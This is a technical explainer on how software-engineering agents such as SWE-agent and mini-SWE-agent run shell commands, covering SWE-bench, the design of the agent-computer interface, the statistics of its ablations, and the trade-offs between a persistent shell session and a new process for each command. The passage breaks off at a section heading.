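# Code-executing and shell-executing tools for software-engineering agents: the SWE-agent design and its safety surface

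## How a language model comes to run code

A software-engineering agent is a language model that repairs or extends programs by running commands on a computer. Like a programmer at a terminal, it lists a project's files, opens some, changes a few lines, runs the tests and reads the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. Princeton University's *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is a research system based on the idea that language models, like human programmers, need a computer interface designed for them.

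Most of what these agents can do depends on their ability to run commands. That ability is also the main source of risk, since a command that deletes a leftover test file can also delete a file somebody needs.

### From text to a running program

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, has to run any commands the model writes. The harness sends the model a prompt that describes the task and the format for replies. The model's reply includes a command, which the harness extracts and passes to a shell (a program, usually bash, that reads typed commands and starts other programs). When the command finishes, the harness adds its output to the next prompt and queries the model again. In the field's terms, the command is an action, its output is an observation, and the cycle is the agent loop.

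The model keeps no memory between turns and has access to its earlier commands only because the harness puts them in the prompt. OpenHands, an open-source harness, starts each turn by building the prompt from a log of past events. It then queries the model, parses the reply into actions, checks whether a person has to approve them, executes them, and writes the observations to the log. If the reply is a message with no action, the turn ends.

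When a shell starts a program, the operating system creates a process, which is one running copy of that program with its own memory. The process writes its results to standard output, a stream of text that would normally appear on the screen but that the harness captures. When the process ends, it returns an exit code, which by convention is zero for success and any other number for failure. Every process also receives environment variables, which are named settings such as the list of folders to search for programs, and often include passwords for online services. Agents in experiments usually work inside a container, a group of processes that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine and supplies with its own files. The container gives each project the exact versions of the libraries it needs and also has a security role.

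A token is the unit of text a model processes, typically a word or part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the models behind SWE-agent's main results, had windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Observations stay in the prompt unless the harness removes them, so a long run can fill the window.

The harness has to extract the command from the model's reply. SWE-agent requires each reply to contain one passage of discussion and exactly one command, in a fixed layout. If a reply breaks the layout, the harness sends back an error message and asks again, and three malformed replies in a row end the run. The alternative is tool calling, in which the model produces a structured record with the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness also has to handle commands that print nothing when they succeed. Yang and colleagues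 noticed that a blank observation often led the model to run more commands to find out what had happened, so their harness inserts a sentence stating that the command ran and produced no output.

### One bug, from report to fix

Pylint is a program that checks Python code for mistakes. It also warns about comments that begin with tags such as TODO, and users can add their own tags. One user reported that a tag made entirely of punctuation, "???", never produced a warning. Yang and colleagues print the full run in which SWE-agent fixed this bug. The run took thirteen commands, and four steps were central to the repair.

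The agent began by reproducing the bug. It wrote a test file with two comments, one tagged "YES" and one tagged "???", and ran pylint on it. The observation contained one warning, for "YES". This confirmed the report and gave the agent a check it could repeat.

To locate the cause, the agent next searched the project for the name of the option, including the two dashes in front. Because of the dashes, the search program treated the name as one of its own options and printed an error. The agent ran the same command again and got the same error, then dropped the dashes and got 24 matches in eleven files. It opened the file that contained nine of the matches.

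Pylint recognised tags with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The pattern required a "word boundary" after the tag, meaning a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such point between a question mark and a colon. The agent made a small edit to the pattern so that either the end of the line or any character other than a letter, digit or underscore could follow the tag.

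Finally, the agent tested the change by rerunning the pylint command. This time the observation contained two warnings. The agent then deleted its test file and submitted.

The agent's fix passed the project's tests but differs from the maintainers' fix, which accepts only a colon, a space or the end of the text after the tag. A comment beginning "???!" would trigger a warning with the agent's fix but not with the maintainers', and no test covers this difference.

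This run is fairly typical of the successful ones. In the main experiment, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 tasks in a median of 12 turns, and 156 of those runs began by creating a file, writing code in it and running it. In an unsuccessful run that the paper also prints, the agent reproduced a bug in the algebra library SymPy, found the right part of a very long file after several poor searches, and then scrolled through the file until it used up its $4 budget.

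### SWE-bench

Both bugs come from SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of the evidence about coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A project's code and its history form a repository. Users report bugs and request features there as issues, and programmers propose changes as pull requests.

The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

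For each task the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests that will grade it. Grading goes as follows:

1. Software restores the original code and installs it.
2. It adds the maintainers' tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.
4. It runs the tests. The tests that the real fix turned from failing to passing must now pass, and so must those that passed all along (a median of 51 per task).

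One failure, or one missing result, and the task counts as unsolved.

Experiments from 2023, in which the models had no loop, show why one helps. The average codebase had 438,000 lines, far more than context windows could then hold, and the average fix touched about 33 of them. A keyword search picked some files, and the model had to write a patch in a single reply. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Given exactly the files that the real fix had changed, it still solved only 4.8%, so most of the difficulty was not in finding the right files.

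Running the full benchmark is expensive, so two subsets are widely used. Lite has 300 tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes. Verified, which the SWE-bench team made with OpenAI, has 500 tasks. Human annotators checked that each description was clear, the tests were correct and the task was solvable from the information given. Scores are only comparable within the same subset.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the loop improved results on SWE-bench Lite. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the tasks when it wrote a patch in one reply from files selected by a search, and 11.00% when it worked turn by turn in a plain Linux shell. The cost per solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.46. These figures are historical. By spring 2026 OpenHands had reached 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding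 agents.

SWE-bench has biases that affect how to interpret later results. All its tasks are in Python, and two projects make up more than half of the benchmark (and nearly two thirds of Lite). The web framework Django supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, and SymPy supplies 386. The hidden tests are also an imperfect measure of whether a patch is correct. When staff at Anthropic read failed runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found some in which the model had patched a symptom when a deeper change was necessary, and others in which it had solved the problem but failed the tests. Tests can also pass a patch that behaves differently from the maintainers' version, as they did with the pylint fix.

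### Model, harness and evaluation harness

A SWE-bench score measures a model and its harness together. Barbaste and colleagues use the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", in which the harness is everything except the model: the loop, the tools, the handling of the prompt and the safety controls. This harness, which many papers call a scaffold, wraps the model so that it can act. The software that grades patches on SWE-bench is also called a harness, but it is an evaluation harness, which wraps a whole agent, sets it tasks and scores the results.

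Harnesses vary widely in size. The smallest in the study, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python, consisting of a loop, a list of messages, and one tool that runs bash commands. Codex has about 1.1 million lines. But all eleven systems use some variant of the same loop, and developers no longer have to write it themselves. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, for instance, documents a package for building Claude Code's loop into other programs, with settings for tools, permissions and cost.

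Comparisons between models need to use the same harness. The SWE-bench team does this with a "bash only" ranking, in which every model runs inside mini-SWE-agent. However, version 1 of mini-SWE-agent read commands out of the model's text and version 2 uses tool calling, and the team warns that results from the two are not necessarily comparable. The same caution applies to claims that one model codes better than another when each ran in its own maker's harness.

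### Where the loop came from

The loop's usual name is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described an agent that at time t has a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

that is, all observations o and actions a so far, and chooses its next action on that basis. Their addition was to let the agent also produce a "thought": a piece of free text that joins the context but has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. A thought might break the task into parts, or record that a plan has failed.

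None of the ReAct paper's tests involved software engineering. In the question-answering tests, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish. Adding thoughts to these actions raised accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several articles, from 25.7% to 27.4%. Reasoning without actions scored 29.4%. In a hand-checked sample, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without actions and none of the failures with ReAct. ReAct made more reasoning errors, though, and a frequent one was repeating the same thoughts and actions. Its gains were larger in interactive settings, such as a text game about household chores, where it beat agents trained on many examples by 34 percentage points.

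Why ReAct prompting worked is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the results in the household game to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts and actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance.

This objection has some force for coding agents, but the loop helps even without a worked example. When Yang and colleagues removed the example from their plain-shell agent, its score on Lite fell from 11.00% to 7.33%, still well above the 2.67% that the same model scored without a loop. They suspect that the example mainly teaches the model to format its commands.

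A year after ReAct had models search Wikipedia, *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) gave them a real shell. It treated code as the action and the result of running it as the observation. Its test environments included a bash shell inside a container, with 200 tasks such as counting certain files or changing permissions, and a database that the model queried in SQL. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the SQL tasks with a single attempt and 73.7% with up to ten turns. On the bash tasks, its success rate rose from 34.0% to 48.5%.

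These jumps overstate what an unaided agent would gain. In the ten-turn setting, the environment stopped the run as soon as the answer was correct, so the model never had to judge whether it was done. GPT-3.5 solved 46.5% of the bash tasks with this automatic stop, but only 20.5% with a ReAct prompt, where it had to decide when to finish. That was worse than the 34.5% it solved in a single attempt. On SQL, the ReAct prompt did better, 58.7% to 47.3%, so the stopping rule does not fully explain the difference between the two setups. Some weaker models could make little use of feedback. Google's text-bison improved only from 11.5% to 12.9% on SQL.

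SWE-agent adopted InterCode's formulation of the task and much of its bash environment, including the container. Its plain-shell baseline is essentially the InterCode setting applied to SWE-bench, and the full system adds its own commands to the shell.

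## The agent-computer interface: what SWE-agent added to the shell

Yang and colleagues call their additions to the shell an agent-computer interface (ACI), the layer between a language model and a computer. The ACI defines the commands the model may use and the format of the output it receives. At each step, it also determines how past commands and observations are presented and combines them with the instructions into one prompt. The harness implements the ACI and also does work that is not shown to the model, such as logging.

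SWE-agent defines its whole agent-computer interface in one configuration file, which points to the prompt templates, the commands, and the code that reads the model's replies. Each command is a short Bash or Python function with a few sentences of description, which the harness copies into the prompt. The researchers could therefore try a different interface by editing this file, without changing the model.

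### Why a model might need its own interface

The idea of an agent-computer interface comes from the study of human-computer interaction. A programmer can do almost everything in a bare terminal, yet many prefer an editor such as VSCode, which has a search panel and marks syntax errors as they type. Yang and colleagues regard language models as "a new category of end users" and argue that they would also benefit from software made for them.

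Models differ from people as users of software. The models of early 2024 could not see well enough to operate graphical programs. People can also skim past irrelevant text easily, while a model has to process every token in its prompt, and distracting text can make its answers worse. The researchers noticed smaller differences while watching GPT-4 Turbo work. For example, it struggled with the arithmetic of line numbers. Scrolling by repeated key presses, which is easy for a person, also takes a model many tokens.

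The other premise is that an interface suited to these differences improves results with the same model, even if it makes nothing new possible. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a tool's capability (the information and actions it provides) from its architecture (how it organises and presents them). The paper lists bash equivalents for the simple search and viewing tools that many coding agents have. SWE-agent's own versions are also mostly a matter of architecture, since an agent with a plain shell can find the same text and print the same lines.

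The point about vision applies less now that some agents operate the same screens as people. Researchers have begun to study interface design for these agents. *Affora* (2026) includes experiments on how established design principles change when the user is a "computer-use agent". *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a study that varies only the interface and holds the task, the agent and the checker fixed. The point about context still applies, because irrelevant output takes up tokens.

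One objection is that the mismatch should be fixed in the software itself. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats ACIs as transitional and proposes redesigning software so that machines can call it directly. This is compatible with both premises above, because the disagreement is about the long term. An agent that has to repair a Python project today still has to work with the existing files and programs.

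### Four design principles

The researchers developed the interface on SWE-bench's development tasks, which are separate from the test tasks. They read the agent's runs, looked for recurring difficulties and changed the interface in response. For a few numerical settings, they ran every combination and kept the best. They drew four principles from this work:

1. Actions should be simple. Many bash commands have dozens of options. A model can use a command with few options and a short description more easily, and with less need for worked examples.
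2. Actions should be compact and efficient. An important operation, such as moving through a file or editing it, should take as few turns as possible.
3. Feedback should be informative but concise. After an edit, for instance, the model should see the changed lines without having to ask for them.
4. Guardrails should keep errors from spreading and speed up recovery. SWE-agent's edit command, for example, rejects a change that introduces a syntax error.

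These principles can conflict. Very simple actions may do so little that the model needs many of them, and concise feedback may leave out the one line that matters. The designers had to work out these trade-offs by trial and error.

### Searching the code

The usual way to search a project from the shell is `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given text. If the text is common, the results can fill much of the context window. `grep` also has many options that change how its output looks, so the model cannot rely on one format. The agent could instead list and print files folder by folder, but this may take many turns and find nothing useful.

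SWE-agent offers three search commands:

- `find_file` looks for files by name.
- `search_dir` looks for a text in all the files of a folder, and lists the files that contain it with the number of matches in each.
- `search_file` looks for a text in one file, and prints each matching line with its line number.

The search commands suit the different clues an issue may contain, such as a file, a class or an error message. If a search finds more than 50 results, the harness shows none of them and prompts the model for a more specific query. This keeps the prompt short, but the model then needs another turn to search again, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge can be expensive.

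### Viewing a file

Printing a file has the same problem as searching. The standard command, `cat`, prints the whole file, however long it is. `head` and `tail` print only the beginning or the end. `sed` can print a range from the middle, but to read further the model has to work out the next range and write the command again. Programs such as `less` keep track of the reader's position, but they are interactive, and SWE-agent's environment does not support interactive programs.

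SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, each with its line number. Above them it prints the file's path and total length, and it also shows how many lines lie above and below the visible part. The model can move with `scroll_down` and `scroll_up`, or jump to a line with `goto`. The harness stores the current position between commands, so the model does not have to calculate it. The line numbers help with editing, because the edit command takes the numbers of the first and last lines to replace.

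One run that Yang and colleagues print shows how the commands work together. The task was to fix a bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. When a program gave the request type ("GET") as raw bytes, the library converted it to text incorrectly, and the server returned an error. The issue identified the file and the faulty line.

The agent searched for the file by name and got two matches, one of which was a copy in a build folder. It opened the other. The viewer showed the first 100 of 671 lines and a count of the 571 below. The faulty line was not among those shown, so the agent searched the file for the name of the conversion function and found it on lines 16 and 428. It then jumped to line 428, and the viewer showed lines 413 to 512. After these four commands, the agent had seen 200 lines of the file, and it made the edit with its next command.

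The agent's fix passed the tests, but it added new conversion code where the maintainers had used an existing library function. Line 21 of the file imports that function, and the agent had seen that line in its first view of the file. So a model may not use the right line even when a good viewer shows it.

The agent can also use the viewer inefficiently. In the failed SymPy run, it kept scrolling although `goto` was available. The researchers had seen this habit during development and added a tip to the prompt recommending `goto` over repeated scrolling.

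### The results in 2024

The 286 tasks that SWE-agent solved with GPT-4 Turbo come to 12.47% of SWE-bench's 2,294. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system without a loop. To separate the effect of the interface from the effect of the loop, the table sets SWE-agent's score on Lite beside those of the plain-shell agent, with and without a demonstration (the worked example in the prompt):

| System (all with GPT-4 Turbo) | Tasks solved | Score on Lite | Cost per solved task |
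|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 22 | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Plain shell, with demonstration | 33 | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, with demonstration | 54 | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The paper's two headline figures for the benefit of the interface use different baselines. The "10.7 percentage points" is the gap between SWE-agent's 18.00% and the 7.33% achieved by a shell agent without a demonstration. The "64%" is SWE-agent's relative improvement over the 11.00% achieved by a shell agent that, like SWE-agent, had a demonstration.

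The comparison is fairer when both agents get the same help. With a demonstration, SWE-agent leads by 7.0 points. Without one, its score falls to 16.3%, 9.0 points above the plain shell. The demonstration raised the shell agent's score by 3.7 points and SWE-agent's by only 1.7. This is consistent with simple commands reducing the need for examples, but a two-point difference is too small to show it.

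The 7-point lead came from all of SWE-agent's features together, including search, the viewer, its own edit command with a syntax check, and the shortening of old observations. The lead was also measured with an earlier model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some later models that are good at bash do as well or better with bash alone.

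The researchers also ran SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, which solved 10.46% of the full benchmark and 13.00% of Lite. They conclude that the interface works with a model they had not developed it for. Claude could use the interface, but they did not run Claude in a plain shell for comparison, so how much the interface helped Claude is unknown.

A second benchmark, HumanEvalFix, has the same limitation. Each task is to fix a bug in a short piece of code. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo fixed 87.7% of the Python tasks, compared with the 47.0% the paper cites for GPT-4. The comparison doesn't include a plain-shell agent, so the gap may come mostly from being able to run the code and try again. Each task also has only one file, so the benchmark barely tests how well an agent searches a project.

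Some of the tasks counted as solved may not have been. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that 48.14% of the successful fixes by SWE-agent with GPT-4 on Lite were suspicious, for example because the solution already appeared in the issue or because the patch was wrong despite passing the tests. Excluding these fixes reduced the score from 18% to 9.33%. This is a serious problem for the absolute score. The effect on the comparison with the plain shell is less clear, since the shell-only agent read the same issues and faced the same tests, but the audit figures cover only SWE-agent.

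### Changing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the interface mattered, Yang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. Every ablation used GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, where the full system scored 18.0%.

The SWE-agent paper reports results for two alternatives to its search commands. With no special search commands, the agent had to rely on the shell's own and scored 15.7%. The second alternative was an "iterative" search modelled on editors such as Vim and VSCode. It showed one match at a time in the file viewer, with some surrounding lines, and let the agent move to the next or previous match. The agent scored 12.0% with this search, which is worse than with no special search commands.

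The iterative search did badly because the agent tended to go through every result when there were many matches, which could use up its budget or its context window. A person would probably look at a few and then try a narrower search. A design that works for people therefore harmed this model's performance, which is the paper's best evidence for its premise that people and models differ as users. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not test the interfaces on people.

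SWE-agent resolved 18.0% of tasks when its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, compared with 14.3% for 30 lines and 12.7% for the whole file. A short view can cut off code the agent needs, while a whole file fills the prompt with irrelevant code.

The agent's remaining failures mostly came from writing or applying the fix, rather than from finding the code. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 unsuccessful runs on Lite by cause. On 15 runs that they had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 87% of the time. In 52.0% of the runs, the agent had written a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and in another 23.4% it got stuck in a series of failed edits. All other causes, including never finding the right file or the right place in it, made up less than a quarter. Better search could therefore have directly prevented only a minority of these failures.

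### How much 300 tasks can show

Each ablation score is the result of 300 tasks that the agent either solved or did not, so some of the differences could be chance. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if one drew a new set of tasks of the same kind. For a success rate p on n tasks it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.18 × 0.82/300) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval around SWE-agent's 18% thus runs from about 14% to 22%.

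If two systems had run on separate sets of 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3 points. But all these systems ran on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise, because an easy task is easy for both. In general, the variance of the difference between scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive when the systems tend to solve the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation wherever it is practicable. The difficulty is that it requires knowing which tasks each system solved, and the ablation table has only total scores.

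The paper does allow a rough estimate, because the researchers ran the full SWE-agent on Lite six times. On average, a single run solved 17.94% of the tasks, and two runs together solved 23.89%. An average pair of runs therefore solved about 72 of the 300 tasks, 36 in both runs and 36 in only one. If two different interfaces disagreed on only as many tasks as two runs of the same interface, the standard error of the difference would be about √36/300, or 2.0 points. They probably disagree on more, which would make the standard error larger.

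The table shows each gap in standard errors, calculated both ways. The true value probably lies between the two columns. By convention, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors counts as statistically significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls a gap of one standard error "very weak" evidence.

| Alternative to the full system | Score | Fewer tasks solved | Gap in standard errors, if tasks were separate | Gap in standard errors, if as similar as two reruns |
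|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search commands | 15.7% | 7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Viewer with 30 lines | 14.3% | 11 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Viewer with whole file | 12.7% | 16 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| One search result at a time | 12.0% | 18 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Plain shell with demonstration | 11.0% | 21 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

There is fairly good evidence that the full system beat the plain shell and that showing search results one at a time hurt performance. The evidence against showing whole files is a little weaker, and the difference between showing 30 and 100 lines is suggestive at best. The experiment does not establish that SWE-agent's search commands were better than `grep`, since a difference of seven tasks could easily be chance.

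Testing several alternatives also makes it more likely that one looks significant by chance. Fan and colleagues address both problems in their own ablations by using McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks on which two systems had different outcomes, and then adjusting for the number of comparisons.

The six reruns don't make the small gaps more believable. Their scores were all between 17.33% and 18.67%, but they used the same 300 tasks, so they don't measure how the system would do on others. The scores may also have been unusually close together. If chance independently decided each of the roughly 36 tasks on which two runs disagree, the standard deviation of the scores should be about 1.4 points, but it was 0.49.

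Larger experiments have found more variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve coding-agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that an improvement of 2 to 3 points in a single run may be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that this range is not universal and that researchers should measure the variation in their own setting.

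All of these calculations also assume that the tasks are independent, which is not quite true. Most Lite tasks come from Django and SymPy, and SWE-agent solved 26% of the Django tasks but only 10% of those from SymPy. Tasks from the same project resemble each other, so the results are less certain for projects outside the benchmark than the standard errors suggest.

Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, a page of SWE-agent's documentation, recommends a viewer length of 100 lines as the one that worked best. The researchers compared 100 lines with 200 on 37 development tasks, averaging five runs for each setting. GPT-4 Turbo did better with 100 lines in all four pairs of settings that differed only in length. In the best pair, it scored 15.1% with 100 lines and 10.8% with 200. Claude 3 Opus did better with 100 lines in two pairs and with 200 in the other two. The advantage of 100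 lines may therefore reflect GPT-4 Turbo more than language models in general.

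## Shell access: separate commands or one lasting session

SWE-agent runs its commands in one bash process that stays alive for the whole task. The same research group later built mini-SWE-agent, which starts a new process for every command. Other harnesses also take one approach or the other. The choice affects what carries over from one command to the next, which programs the agent can use, and how much a reviewer can learn from a single logged command.

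### What carries over between commands

Each process has a working directory (the folder where it looks for files given without a full path) and its own copy of the environment variables. A process inherits both from the process that starts it, but its changes to them disappear when it ends. Changes to files last in either design because files are stored on disk.

Suppose an agent has to test a web shop in the folder `/work/shop`, and the tests read a variable called `APP_MODE` to decide which database to use. The agent issues three commands in three turns:

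| Command | One lasting session | A new process each time |
|---|---|---|
| `cd /work/shop` | The shell moves to the folder | A shell moves to the folder, then ends |
| `export APP_MODE=test` | The same shell stores the setting | A second shell stores the setting, then ends |
| `pytest` | The shop's tests run with the setting | pytest runs in the default folder, without the setting |

If each command runs in a separate process, pytest might find no tests, or it might run them against the wrong database. The first two commands succeed silently in both designs, so the model gets no warning.

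The remedy is to put everything into a single command:

`cd /work/shop && APP_MODE=test pytest`

With `&&`, pytest runs only if the directory change succeeded. The agent has to repeat the prefix with every later command that needs it, which adds a few tokens each time.

mini-SWE-agent's prompt tells the model to do this. Barbaste and colleagues give the recommended pattern as `MY_VAR=val cd /path && ...`. Copied literally, it restores the directory but loses the variable, because bash applies an assignment in front of a command to that command only, which here is `cd`. The assignment has to come after the `&&`, as in the example above.

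Harnesses that run each command in a separate process differ in how they handle the working directory. The shell tool that Fan and colleagues describe starts every command in the project's main folder by default. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the model has to set the directory itself when it matters.

### Why a session is hard to run

When a harness runs each command as a separate process, the operating system reports when the process ends and what its exit code is. In a lasting session, the harness gets no such signal because the shell keeps running after the command finishes. If no output arrives, the command may be finished, still computing, or waiting for input.

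The SWE-agent team tried several ways to tell these apart, such as watching the running processes or waiting for the shell's prompt to come back. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, all of them were "flaky".

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who give Claude a shell, recommends a marker. After each command, the harness types a second command that prints a long random string. It then collects output until the string appears. This works for most commands, but some ordinary events defeat it:

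- A program asks a question. It may read the line that was supposed to print the marker as its answer, or wait indefinitely.
- The model forgets a closing quotation mark. The shell treats the marker command as more of the quoted text and waits for the rest. A separate process would stop at once with a syntax error.
- The output doesn't end with a line break. The marker then lands on the same line as the last of the output, and the guide's sample code discards that line.
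- The command is `exit`, which ends the shell itself.

If the harness interrupts a command, such as a slow test run, and sends another, leftover output from the first may arrive late and look like the second command's result. The guide's solution is to kill the shell and everything it started, then open a new one. This is reliable, but the agent loses its working directory, variables and running programs, which were the reason for having a session.

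Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, avoid the guesswork by using operating system data on what each process is doing. Ten times a second, their software checks whether any part of the running command is trying to read keyboard input. If this lasts for a second, with no output and almost no computation, the software reports to the model that the command is waiting for input. In their tests, it detected 85.0% of the waits and raised no false alarms.

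### SWE-ReX

SWE-agent leaves these problems to a separate package, *SWE-ReX*, which runs shell sessions for an agent, recognises when a command has finished, and returns the output and exit code. A common way to detect that a command has finished is to give the shell an unusual prompt and read the output until that prompt reappears. The harness can then read the exit code from bash's `$?` variable.

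Unlike the original SWE-agent environment, SWE-ReX also supports interactive programs such as gdb, a debugger that pauses a program at a chosen line so that the user can inspect its variables. The agent starts gdb in one turn and sends it instructions in later turns. It is harder to tell when an instruction has finished, because the shell's prompt doesn't return until gdb closes, so the harness has to look for gdb's own prompt.

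An agent can have several sessions open at once. It could keep a debugger paused in one, try out Python code in another and search files in a third. The sessions can run on the same machine, in a container or on a rented server without changes to the agent's code. The developers say that separating the agent's code from the environment where its commands run has made SWE-agent more stable and easier to maintain. With this setup, they have run SWE-agent on 30 SWE-bench tasks in parallel.

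### Why mini-SWE-agent dropped the session

mini-SWE-agent, with its core of about 100 lines and bash as its only tool, removes the need for most of this machinery. For each action it calls `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function that starts a program, waits for it to end, and returns its output and exit code.

The FAQ gives three reasons for abandoning the session: it is hard to know when a command has ended, a bad command can kill the shell, and an interrupt can disturb the shell and the output that follows. mini-swe-agent's project page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, adds that a developer can move the agent into a container by replacing `subprocess.run` with `docker exec`, which runs one command inside an existing container. The harness doesn't have to maintain a connection to an open shell, which makes it easier to run many agents at once.

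Separate processes still need some supervision. Barbaste and colleagues found that the July 2026 version no longer uses `subprocess.run` in its simplest form. It wraps the call so that when a command times out, the harness also kills the other processes in the command's process group. Otherwise a test program started by the command could keep running.

The developers recommend mini-SWE-agent over SWE-agent as the default. They argue that its limitations are not a problem in practice, citing its high SWE-bench scores. Those scores are good evidence for tasks like those in SWE-bench, where an agent mostly reads files, edits them and runs tests that end by themselves. They are much weaker evidence for work that needs a running server or a debugger. The developers also don't directly compare the two ways of running commands. They base their case for better stability on their considerable experience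 of maintaining both systems.

### The case for keeping something alive

With Anthropic's bash tool, by contrast, the developer's program keeps one bash process open and runs all of Claude's commands in it. The working directory, variables and any running programs carry over to the next command. Claude can ask for a restart, which clears all three. Developers can't change the format of Claude's requests, because it is built into the model.

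One argument for a lasting session is that it matches what models have learned. People usually type `cd` once and then work in that folder, and models train on many examples of this. *Orchestral AI* (2026), which describes a framework with optional persistent sessions, argues that tools should fit these expectations so that the model doesn't have to adapt. This is plausible for models that would otherwise leave the directory out of later commands. However, according to the mini-SWE-agent FAQ, some models, including Claude, add the directory to every command without being told to.

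An earlier version of Anthropic's page made a stronger claim, since removed, that with a persistent session Claude showed "strong performance gains" on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks. The page gave no figures for this claim and didn't specify the alternative, which could have been separate commands or no shell at all.

The better argument concerns programs that have to keep running. An agent that is repairing a website may need to start the server in one turn and request a page in the next. No prefix can do this, since the server must still be running when the request arrives. But the harness can do it without a lasting shell, by leaving the server running in the background and saving its output to a file. Docker's *Shell Tool*, for example, runs each command in a fresh shell, and Docker provides separate tools for background jobs.

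An agent using a debugger also has to send it instructions while it runs, which a lasting shell doesn't guarantee either. Anthropic's tool, for example, keeps the shell alive but can't run commands that wait for input, such as text editors and password prompts. An agent may therefore need remembered settings, background programs, and a way to type into a running program. A harness can provide each of these without the others, and prefixes replace only the remembered settings.

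Background programs create extra work for the agent, which has to find out what they are doing. RECEIPT studied the logs of six developers who used Claude Code on a commercial product. Of 52,953 shell calls, 2,910 (about one in eighteen) only checked whether a process was still running.

### How often commands fail to return

RECEIPT also has the only available figures that compare these designs in use. It examined public submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and counted the shell calls that had "not returned", meaning calls that timed out, were still running when the harness checked, moved to the background, or were stopped by the harness.

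The submissions connected to programs in four ways. Some used a pipe, which is a plain channel for text between two programs. Others used a pseudo-terminal, which imitates a keyboard and screen so that programs behave as they would for a person. A third group used a terminal multiplexer, which keeps whole terminals open while the harness types into them and reads the screen. The fourth group used a persistent shell session.

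| Connection | Calls observed | Calls not returned | Runs with at least one such call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal multiplexer | 205,500 | 6.0% | 56.1% |
| Pseudo-terminal | 51,924 | 6.6% | 40.2% |
| Persistent shell session | 60,074 | 2.3% | 21.8% |
| Pipes | 138,587 | 0.7% | 8.5% |

The differences are large and fit the mini-SWE-agent developers' complaints, but this was not a controlled test. The groups used different harnesses and models, and the harnesses waited different lengths of time before checking whether a command had returned. Codex, which uses a pseudo-terminal, returns control to the model after 10 seconds by default, so a healthy 15-second test run would count as not returned. A server that the agent left running on purpose could also count.

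A call can also return without having done its job. Seven of the eight harnesses the researchers tested close a command's input when no terminal is attached. A program that prompts for input then receives an end-of-file signal instead of an answer, and many programs fall back on a default. The researchers ran 158 command-line invocations that normally prompt the user and checked whether the requested action had happened. With closed input, 18 of 156 valid cases returned exit code zero without performing the action. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally require. With a terminal at which nobody typed, 123 of 125 hung.

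Hanging is visible but uses many more tokens. On 15 pairs of test tasks, an agent used 2.9 times as many tokens when a question at a plain terminal went unanswered. A false success uses few extra tokens at the time, but it can mislead the agent about everything that follows. Keeping the input open and telling the model that a program was waiting reduced false claims of success from 34 to 9 across five models. The 0.7% in the table leaves out silent failures, so it is not a failure rate for pipes.

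### What the main products use

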